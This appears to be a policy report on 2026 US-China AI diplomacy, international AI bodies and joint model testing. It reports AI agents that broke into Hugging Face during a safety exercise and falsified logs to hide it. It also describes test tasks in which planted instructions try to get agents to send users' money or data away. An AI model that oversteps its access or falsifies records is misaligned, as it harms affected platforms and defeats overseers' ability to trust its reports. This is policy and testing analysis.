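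Over the summer, Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious of the planned AI talks. According to Asia Times (2026), they claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was getting ahead, and they predicted tighter American controls whatever happened.

The first exchange took place in the United States on the weekend before Xi's state visit of 23–25 September. It was part of the eighth round of trade talks, as the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also took charge of AI. This gave AI two senior negotiators who meet often, but it also meant that a trade dispute could easily interrupt the AI talks.

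After the summit, each government published its own account of what the presidents had agreed. The American wording below comes from the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and from a foreign ministry statement in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

| | White House | Chinese government |
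|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both countries will say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

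The texts match on everything that matters for safety but differ over the name. The White House claimed that Beijing had adopted its wording, while Beijing confirmed only that it respected that wording. This difference is harmless in a press release, but an agreement on what to report would need one term with one definition.

The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This work is separate from the AI channel but could matter as much if one side mistook an AI accident for an attack.

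Bessent suggested that later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for governing AI worldwide and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role (both in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Bessent's topics resemble those the London scientists chose in April. Guo's answer shows that Beijing still wants the wider conversation it wanted in Geneva, but no longer treats that as a reason to avoid the narrower one.

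### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

He described the agreement in three ways in the same interview: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no major military operation should start without a human being involved. These are different rules. For example, a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would seem to break the first, but probably not the other two.

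The published record only partly supports Bessent. In the Chinese account, which Global Times took from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not specifically mention the armed forces. VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but the White House did not answer a request for more detail (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

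Bessent is probably right that the presidents said something like this, since he travelled with Trump and the idea fits both Xi's published remark and the Lima statement. But an oral understanding that one side has described in three different ways gives military planners very little to follow. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be very difficult because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

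A human can also be involved without deciding much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can act faster than its enemies. Liao said commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless clear rules set out which decisions people must make. The American military is also expanding its use of AI and drones, and in September the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command for that purpose.

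### Did the November round take place?

There seems to be no public report of a separate round of AI talks in November. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. In the same speech, he described plans for exchanges on testing and human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Party representatives, business people and scholars met in Beijing on 12 November for a "political dialogue" on US-China relations in general, according to Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026). This meeting is easy to confuse with the AI round, but the two were separate.

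The governments might count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, which is how The Korea Times interpreted the White House's wording in September. If so, they met the deadline, but two presidents with a long agenda are unlikely to have compared test methods. Alternatively, officials may have met without announcing it. The experts VOA interviewed beforehand had set a low standard for success, a first exchange about recent incidents, safety practices and risks, but neither government has publicly claimed to have met it.

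Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters (via AsiaOne) expected them to discuss tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce. The truce was due to expire on 10 November, but the two sides extended it by two months, so trade will be urgent in Miami. It isn't clear whether AI will be on the agenda.

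### What does an incident channel need?

The September texts promise a channel but leave out almost all the details it would need to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but a government may not know what an AI company's agents have recently done, whereas it usually knows when it has launched a missile.

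The first requirement is therefore domestic. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that both governments would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Companies have reasons to stay quiet, since a report may lead to lawsuits or an investigation, and they would have another if they thought the details might reach the other country's government or their competitors there.

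The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for sending alerts. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold gives earlier warning but could produce so many alerts that people stop reading them, while a high one might delay the first alert until after serious harm has occurred.

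Each government would also need someone to answer the other. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. That would be simpler for the United States, which could use its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CnAISDA is not a comparable office, so Beijing would probably have to give the job to a ministry or its internet regulator.

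Protecting secrets is harder. A useful warning might reveal how the sender detected a model's escape from its test environment, or how the model escaped, which would help others repeat it. Triolo thought the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protected sensitive information. The first message could leave out the cause and contain only what the other side needs to defend itself, such as the affected systems and the addresses the agents are using.

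Finally, both sides need a procedure for the hours after an alert. It should specify who confirms receipt and how quickly, who may ask questions, how the sender corrects a mistake, and when to notify a president immediately. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should reach the leaders of both countries quickly.

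Sisson also distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel should work best for accidents and for attacks by criminals, which neither government wants. Neither government will use it to announce its own attack, and if one denies an attack, the other will have to decide whether to believe the denial.

### Who would have called whom about Hugging Face?

According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and press coverage of it date the attack to 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face's disclosure to 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

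Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so Hugging Face, and later OpenAI, would first have called the US government. Washington would then have had to decide whether to tell Beijing. Under Triolo's trigger, it would have done so because the agents gained unauthorised access to a system in one of the two countries. Under Chan's trigger, it might not have told Beijing unless the economic damage was serious.

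Washington still had a good reason to tell Beijing, because Chinese companies publish many of their open-weight models on Hugging Face and would have wanted to know whether anyone had tampered with the models. But the channel would have added little in this case, because Washington could not have explained the cause before 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

It would have mattered much more if the agents had broken into a Chinese platform. Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from American systems and using false logs to cover their tracks, which looks like a state attack. For at least a week, an American official who truthfully denied any knowledge of it would have sounded as if they were lying.

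Beijing would therefore have had to call first, to ask a question rather than give a warning. Washington could then have asked its AI companies to check their own systems, and OpenAI might have found its agents sooner. A channel designed only for governments to report their own incidents would not cover this case, because the country where an incident starts may be the last to find out. The false logs are another reason for caution, since a government that relied on them could unknowingly pass on a wrong explanation.

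Governments are also quick to assume the other side is responsible. Bessent claimed on 20 November that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models", but the year's best-known attack, the Hugging Face attack, came from American models.

### Liu Chong's proposal for graded alerts

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), has proposed graded response levels and a shared vocabulary for AI risks. CICIR is a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, so its scholars are close to the officials who would have to handle alerts about these risks, but their ideas aren't necessarily government policy.

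Graded levels would remove much of the disagreement about the threshold. For example, if an agent accessed a website without authorisation, technical staff could send their counterparts a written notice within a few days. A cyberattack that closed a hospital could require a call between senior officials within hours. Anything that touched nuclear command systems would go straight to the leaders. Triolo, Chan and Sisson would then each have described a different level of the same system, and frequent low-level notices would keep staff in practice for a serious alert.

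The weakness of any such scale is that someone has to choose the level early, before the facts are clear. On 13 July, nobody could have said how serious the Hugging Face attack was. A government might also be tempted to grade its own companies' accidents too low. Allowing either side to raise the level, but requiring both to agree before lowering it, would help with both problems.

The two governments need a shared vocabulary. One says "super intelligence" where the other says "artificial intelligence", and the Chinese *anquan* is broader than the English "safety". Even "human control" is uncertain, as Bessent's three versions show. Agreeing on definitions is slow, but it would be a sensible subject for the next round because it reveals no secrets and would not require either side to give up any part of its AI industry.

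### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued interim rules that restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers, including those rented in overseas data centres. The rules also increase scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote them, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury, which Bessent heads, was thus preparing the dialogue with China and the new restrictions at the same time.

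China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced. Xi still met Trump and called for more communication on AI risks. That is some evidence that Beijing wants the safety talks for their own sake, or at least doesn't make them conditional on chips.

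The argument for a bargain is that chips are one of the few things the United States could offer that China might accept in return for real limits while China is still behind. If the United States allowed China more computing power in exchange for, say, outside testing of China's strongest models before release, both countries would be safer than under a promise with nothing to enforce it. Rented computing power would suit such a bargain especially well because the owner can switch it off if the customer breaks the agreement, while a chip already in China is much harder to take back. The November rules closed off rented access.

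Opponents of a bargain argue that the trade would be uneven, because China would gain computing power at once while the United States would get commitments it could not fully check. They also argue that the reward might teach Beijing to hold back on safety until it is offered something in return. Bessent takes a similar position. He called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence against them was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He also insisted that keeping humans in charge of military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

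The US also has a problem with what it can offer in return. Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, has attracted few Chinese orders, which Bessent attributed to China's efforts to build its own supply. If that is the reason, offering more H200s would win few concessions, and the US would have to offer better chips, which it least wants to sell. Bessent also thinks China's own chips are many years behind, although he has an interest in saying so. If he is wrong, American chips will quickly become less useful as a bargaining tool.

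China agreed to the incident channel in September without any public concession on chips, so the channel does not seem to require a bargain. But Beijing seems unlikely to accept limits on development unless it gets more computing power in return, and this administration seems just as unlikely to offer it.

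## Which international bodies deal with AI safety, and who belongs to them?

None of the main international bodies that deal with AI safety can currently make a country test its models or withdraw a dangerous one. The United States and China both take part in the AI summits and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but these produce only discussion and voluntary declarations. China does not belong to the G7 or the American-led Pax Silica group, and the United States does not belong to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026.

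| Body | Members | Powers | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Vary by summit; the United States and China attend | None | Gave rise to the International AI Safety Report and to companies' safety promises |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states | None | Safety is one of four themes for discussion |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, including China and Russia | A council that can decide by a two-thirds vote | Safety is one of four purposes; no projects yet |
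| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven rich democracies and the EU | None | Companies publish reports on how they manage risks |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | None, but some grant money | None; it deals with supply chains |

### How safety slipped down the summit agenda

Britain held the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also backed the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report. In Seoul in May 2024, companies made promises on intolerable risks, and 27 countries and the EU signed a statement agreeing to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China attended but did not sign it.

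France renamed the event the AI Action Summit in 2025 and gave much more time to investment and jobs. About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", while the British government complained that the statement did too little to address national security.

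"Safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. Companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, whereas in Seoul they had promised to define the risks they would not accept.

The New Delhi declaration had about three times as many supporters as Bletchley's, but they agreed to less on safety. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of agreement on safety. The summit series also has no permanent secretariat or budget, so each host largely sets the agenda. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027 and could give safety more time again, though doing so would risk another American refusal.

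### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, in the same resolution that created the UN scientific panel. The Dialogue lets governments discuss AI with companies, scientists and campaigners, but it cannot make law. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees no discussion at the UN of a treaty regulating AI.

All 193 UN member states could take part in the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The themes were safety, AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human rights and oversight. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of governance and for controls on autonomous weapons. A European Commission official warned of a race to the bottom.

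The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, mostly talked about other topics. The United States sent a White House science adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The US argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which relays Reuters reporting.

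The organisers had spent six months consulting governments and other groups, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, as Tanner and colleagues report, while most of the others ranked safety first. (Capacity-building means helping countries with fewer resources to gain the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI.)

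Governments may still care about safety despite this ranking. A country needs people who can evaluate frontier models before it can do much about dangerous ones, so capacity-building can be a first step towards safety. But it can also mean cheap computing power and help with using AI in farming or hospitals, which would leave a government no better able to recognise a dangerous model. The ranking matters because governments, unlike the other groups, vote on UN resolutions. Supporters of safety work will probably make more progress at the UN if they offer training and test equipment along with their warnings.

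At the July policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised, some experts thought the Geneva discussion had given developing countries their first real chance to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract and the next steps unclear.

The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Dialogue. The General Assembly has not authorised any sessions after that, although the scientific panel's members serve for three years. If member states don't extend the Dialogue's mandate, the panel will keep producing evidence after the forum meant to discuss it has closed.

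### The G7 and Pax Silica

The G7 started its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when Japan held the presidency. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies building advanced AI, and a reporting framework in which companies answer the same questions about how they find and reduce risks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. This is more practical safety work than that of the summits or the UN Dialogue, because outsiders can compare the companies' answers. But the companies report on their own practices, and they face no penalty for staying away or answering vaguely.

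The G7 updated the framework in May 2026. The new version draws on more data sources, and its supporters are encouraging the use of the OECD's existing system for classifying AI incidents. G7 leaders met a month later at Évian in France, but their final texts didn't mention the process. The leaders had lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and issued declarations, including one on protecting children online. Apart from child safety, the talks on AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

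Pax Silica has even less to do with AI safety. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and Kazakhstan, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The declaration they signed isn't binding. The department plans three awards of between $1 million and $50 million each. The first would fund a system to certify and speed up shipments of chips and minerals through Panama. At the July dialogue, several experts asked what Pax Silica offered, since it has no public plan. After Washington held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

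The shipping system could help with AI safety, although the department hasn't proposed using it that way. Anyone checking a limit on computing power would need to know where the advanced chips are, and a reliable record of shipments would help. But China would hardly trust a record that the United States controlled, so the system would first need some form of shared or neutral management.

### What WAICO's founding agreement contains

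Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 AI conference in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu of the Chinese foreign ministry said at the time that WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

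Magliveras has analysed the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: making AI available to all, expanding cooperation, narrowing the gap in access, and dealing with AI's risks while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists what it should do:

- match countries that need AI products or services with those that can supply them;
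- help countries build capacity;
- coordinate members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- support joint research and open-source software;
- promote global governance in line with the UN's work;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

None of these functions specifically concerns testing frontier models, reporting incidents or preventing loss of control. The third function could cover all these tasks if members chose, because a technical standard might specify how to test a model for dangerous abilities. But by November 2026, the Chinese government was describing WAICO mainly as a development body. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said it would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

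The chair's statement from the 2026 Shanghai conference, where China presented WAICO, goes further on safety than the agreement does. It includes calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, ways to trace what they do, and global emergency response (as published by Jiemian). But it gives none of these tasks to WAICO. Its paragraph on the organisation is about helping developing countries catch up.

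### Who decides, and who pays?

WAICO has a Council, where members make decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a proposal passes with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

If all 29 original signatories join, the quorum is 20, and a proposal needs 14 votes if exactly 20 members attend and vote. (Magliveras gives 13, but that is only 65% of 20.) With 38 members, the quorum rises to 26 and the smallest winning vote to 18. China could not pass a proposal alone, and if all 38 members voted, it would need 12 others to block one.

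The first few members will have much more influence than later ones, because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. With three members, two make a quorum. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then carry a decision, though only if the other member present abstained and the rules didn't count abstentions as votes. Even without an abstention, two members voting together could decide anything, which is also worrying. The Council still has to write its rules of procedure and financial regulations, so the earliest members could settle these for everyone who joins later.

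A low threshold at least lets WAICO start work without waiting years for its slowest members. Magliveras notes that fewer than half of the eligible states have signed the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, and that none had ratified it when he wrote in August 2026.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and Guo said China was the first to do so. Russia's government accepted it later that month (Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*), making two of the three required approvals. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree, so Klerk.ru may have confused the two. No third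 ratification is known, so it is unclear whether WAICO legally existed by early December.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into ten classes, plus another for the least developed. The Council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, provided it doesn't distort WAICO's aims, and the organisation can earn income from its projects. If China and its companies provide most of the money, they may have much more influence than China's one vote would give them.

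### Is WAICO a channel for excluded countries or a rival order?

On one reading, WAICO gives a voice to countries that other groups leave out, and its membership fits this well. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). The full list has 37 countries, including 16 from Asia and 13 from Africa (*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European office that follows standards policy in China). Guo has since put the number of founding members at 38.

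None of the 37 belongs to the G7 or the EU. Ten of the first 29 signatories were African, although experts at the July dialogue said WAICO had few African participants. The experts also dismissed it as mostly for show, and they were right that its members had made no clear commitments. According to TNW, an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

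These countries do all have a seat at the UN Dialogue, but it can't give them technology or money. China can offer both, which probably explains WAICO's appeal better than a lack of forums does.

The other reading is that Beijing is building a rival order, in which members would adopt Chinese technology and then Chinese rules. China proposed WAICO, hosts its headquarters in Shanghai and keeps the treaty documents. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Because most members have limited technical capabilities, SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be genuinely pluralist or will lead them to adopt Chinese-led standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, puts harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. *Waico*,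 an opinion piece in The Business Times, argues that the organisation could shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. That is plausible, because a ministry that trains its staff on Chinese models is likely to adopt the tests that come with them.

China has nevertheless invited its rivals to join. It approached the European Commission in October, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which relays the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, relaying the South China Morning Post). Neither was likely to accept, but China was still taking at least a small risk, because a large group of new Western members could block its proposals.

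The members also don't act as a bloc. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Brazil and Kenya were partner countries at the G7 summit in Évian a month before they signed. Thailand's prime minister attended the Shanghai conference, but Thailand isn't on SESEC's list. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports about 80 countries and organisations at the high-level meeting, so many guests evidently attended without signing.

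The first reading better explains why most members joined, and the second better explains what China could gain if the organisation grows. The Council's early decisions will show which matters more in practice. If the Council adopts international standards and outside donors share the costs, WAICO will look like a development agency. If it adopts Chinese standards that other countries don't accept, WAICO's members may have to choose between two sets of standards.

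### Do overlapping bodies help or hinder agreement on safety?

Because there are several bodies, work can continue in one when another stalls. The United States opposed the UN scientific panel but still takes part in the G7, and China, which is not in the G7, can support the panel. Ideas also spread between the bodies. Experts at the July dialogue thought the different forums were converging on a common list of risks, partly because of the two big scientific reviews. They noted that the International AI Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law.

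The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), a policy paper from Cambridge, also suggests that countries don't need a single body or set of principles. It draws on 714 documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, and recommends cooperation on specific subjects, where practical results can come first. This suits AI safety, since two countries can agree on a test for cyberattack skills while disagreeing about free speech. But China belongs to neither the OECD nor NATO, so the documents are better evidence of what Western governments will accept than of what China will accept.

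Overlap also creates problems. Between mid-June and late July 2026, governments could send people to meetings in Évian, Washington, Geneva and Shanghai. A large foreign ministry can manage that, but a small country with two or three AI specialists has to choose, and it will often pick the meeting that offers training or computing power. Hosts also compete for attention, which encourages broad declarations that everyone can sign. In the chair's statement from the Shanghai conference, where China presented a new organisation, participants asked for attention to the "fragmentation of global AI governance".

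There is little evidence so far that the number of bodies has prevented an agreement on safety. The most concrete recent step, the American-Chinese incident channel, came from direct talks between the two governments. In July the experts doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific issues. Merging the bodies would not remove the distrust between the two governments, and a merged body might give each more chances to block the other.

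The greater danger is that two bodies will write incompatible rules for the same thing. Experts at the July dialogue warned that the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents, and that different methods of reporting incidents could make it impossible to compare countries. If WAICO classified incidents its own way while the G7 used the OECD's classification, the same event might count as serious in one system and minor in the other. California and New York have shown one way to avoid this by coordinating their definitions of an AI incident while keeping separate laws. WAICO and the OECD could do the same without either joining the other, and it would be easiest before WAICO adopts its own classification.

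## Can countries share tests and standards for AI?

Nine countries and the European Union already share methods for testing AI through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. No two governments are known to accept each other's safety tests of frontier models in place of their own. The network's joint exercises show that small differences in method can change a result a great deal.

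### From a test to a law

A *test* is a task for a model plus a way to score the result. For example, a tester might ask for a phishing email and record whether the model refuses. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tests that many testers use so that they can compare scores. A *technical standard* is a document in which a recognised body sets out how to do something, such as how to run a benchmark and report the score. Companies don't have to follow a standard unless a law or contract requires it. A *legal requirement* is a duty that a state can enforce, for example with a fine or a ban.

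The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for testers, uses "evaluation" differently, to mean a single set of tasks, which many others call a benchmark.

If enough testers use the same method, a standards body can write it into a standard, which a government can then cite in law. Governments need standards because laws are usually too general to test against. For example, China's 2023 rules on generative AI didn't set a pass mark for companies' tests. TC260 added one in its 2024 requirements, and China adopted a version of those requirements as a national standard in 2025.

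The EU's AI Act works similarly. It sets out broad duties, and a company that follows an approved European standard can presume it meets the matching duty. Tanner and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, partly because the standards were late. For general-purpose models, companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code calls for evaluations that other people can reproduce and whose results hold outside the test.

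### The network of AI safety institutes

The network grew out of a statement that governments signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024). The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had no AI safety institute at the time. CnAISDA appeared three months later, but China had still not joined the network by July 2026.

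In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name (MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). Britain, which became the coordinator, said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Britain and the United States had already removed the word from their own institutes' names that year, so the change may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

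*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists eight principles that the members have agreed on. For example, testers should decide what they are measuring before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. The members did not agree on how much information testers should share.

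They completed the guide for testers in July 2026, at a meeting in Seoul alongside the machine learning conference ICML. The guide covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, scores the answers. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, most of the problems specific to testing agents, and studies of whether a model actually helps people do harm. These omitted tests matter most for preventing cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

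### What happened when countries tested together?

American, British and Singaporean testers ran a small pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024. Every member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes except the United States took part in the two larger exercises that followed.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these exercises, in which the institutes tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

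One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in languages other than English, and jailbreaks were the biggest weakness.

The results also depended on who scored the answers. Japanese reviewers judged 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, a failure rate of 20%. An AI judge caught only 41 of those 81, which put the rate at 10%. Local law mattered too. Canadian reviewers, who checked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that a question about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because the copyright had expired in Canada.

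The other exercise tested AI agents, and its results came out in July 2025 (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, an agent doing a harmless job came across a planted instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. Of the two models tested, one behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%.

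Canadian testers found that agents sometimes looked safer when tested in Farsi because they could not work the tools they needed to do harm, rather than because they were careful. Those agents may become more dangerous as their Farsi improves.

Testers also reported different figures for the same measurement. Canada put the better model's pass rate in English at 57.1%, and France put it at 60%. The difference might come from how each country treated runs that reviewers could not judge.

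France and South Korea also tried changes of their own. France used a different model and rewrote the AI judge's instructions. South Korea found that larger models were generally safer and that varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, had no significant effect on safety.

Britain led a part on hacking, and the EU's AI Office and Australia also ran tests. They gave two open-weight models 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. The American testing center provided the Cybench software. The three teams first ran the same baseline test, then each changed different settings.

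Most changes made little difference, but one model's average score on Intercode fell by 39% as testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15. The report's closing summary contradicts the detailed results by attributing this sensitivity to the other model.

### When do two results really differ?

Suppose two institutes each test the same model on 200 tasks, drawn separately from the same large pool. The model fails 60 tasks (30%) at one institute and 76 (38%) at the other. The institutes may have run the tests differently, or one may have drawn harder tasks by chance.

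The standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance. For the difference between two failure rates, it is the square root of (0.30 × 0.70 / 200) + (0.38 × 0.62 / 200), which is about 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points. The 8-point gap is therefore about 1.7 standard errors. Researchers usually look for a gap of about two standard errors before they treat it as real. If both institutes used identical methods, they would still get a gap at least this large about 9% of the time.

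This doesn't show that the institutes' methods agree, either. The data are compatible with anything from no difference to a gap of about 17 points. With 800 tasks each, the standard error would halve, and the same 8-point gap would be about 3.4 standard errors. Each institute would need about 550 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 8-point difference.

The institutes could also use the same 200 tasks, so that neither could happen to draw harder ones. Suppose the model failed 20 tasks only at the second institute and four only at the first. The gap would still be 16 tasks, or 8 percentage points, but its standard error would be the square root of 24, or about 4.9 tasks. A gap of about 3.3 standard errors would be strong evidence that the institutes were doing something differently.

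To find out what, they would both need to follow the same written instructions, or protocol. The joint exercises give examples of what a protocol must specify.

| What to fix | What went wrong or could mislead |
|---|---|
| Prompts | One Intercode task named the wrong file, which made four of ten attempts fail |
| Tools | Both models failed another task ten times out of ten, probably because they could not download a file |
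| Number of attempts | One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others |
| Scoring | Human reviewers found twice as many unacceptable Japanese answers as the AI judge |
| Sample size | With 156 tasks, a two-point difference is only about three tasks |

Institutes can easily overlook differences in how they count attempts. If one counts a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, and another reports the average success rate over ten attempts, the first will report a much higher score for the same model.

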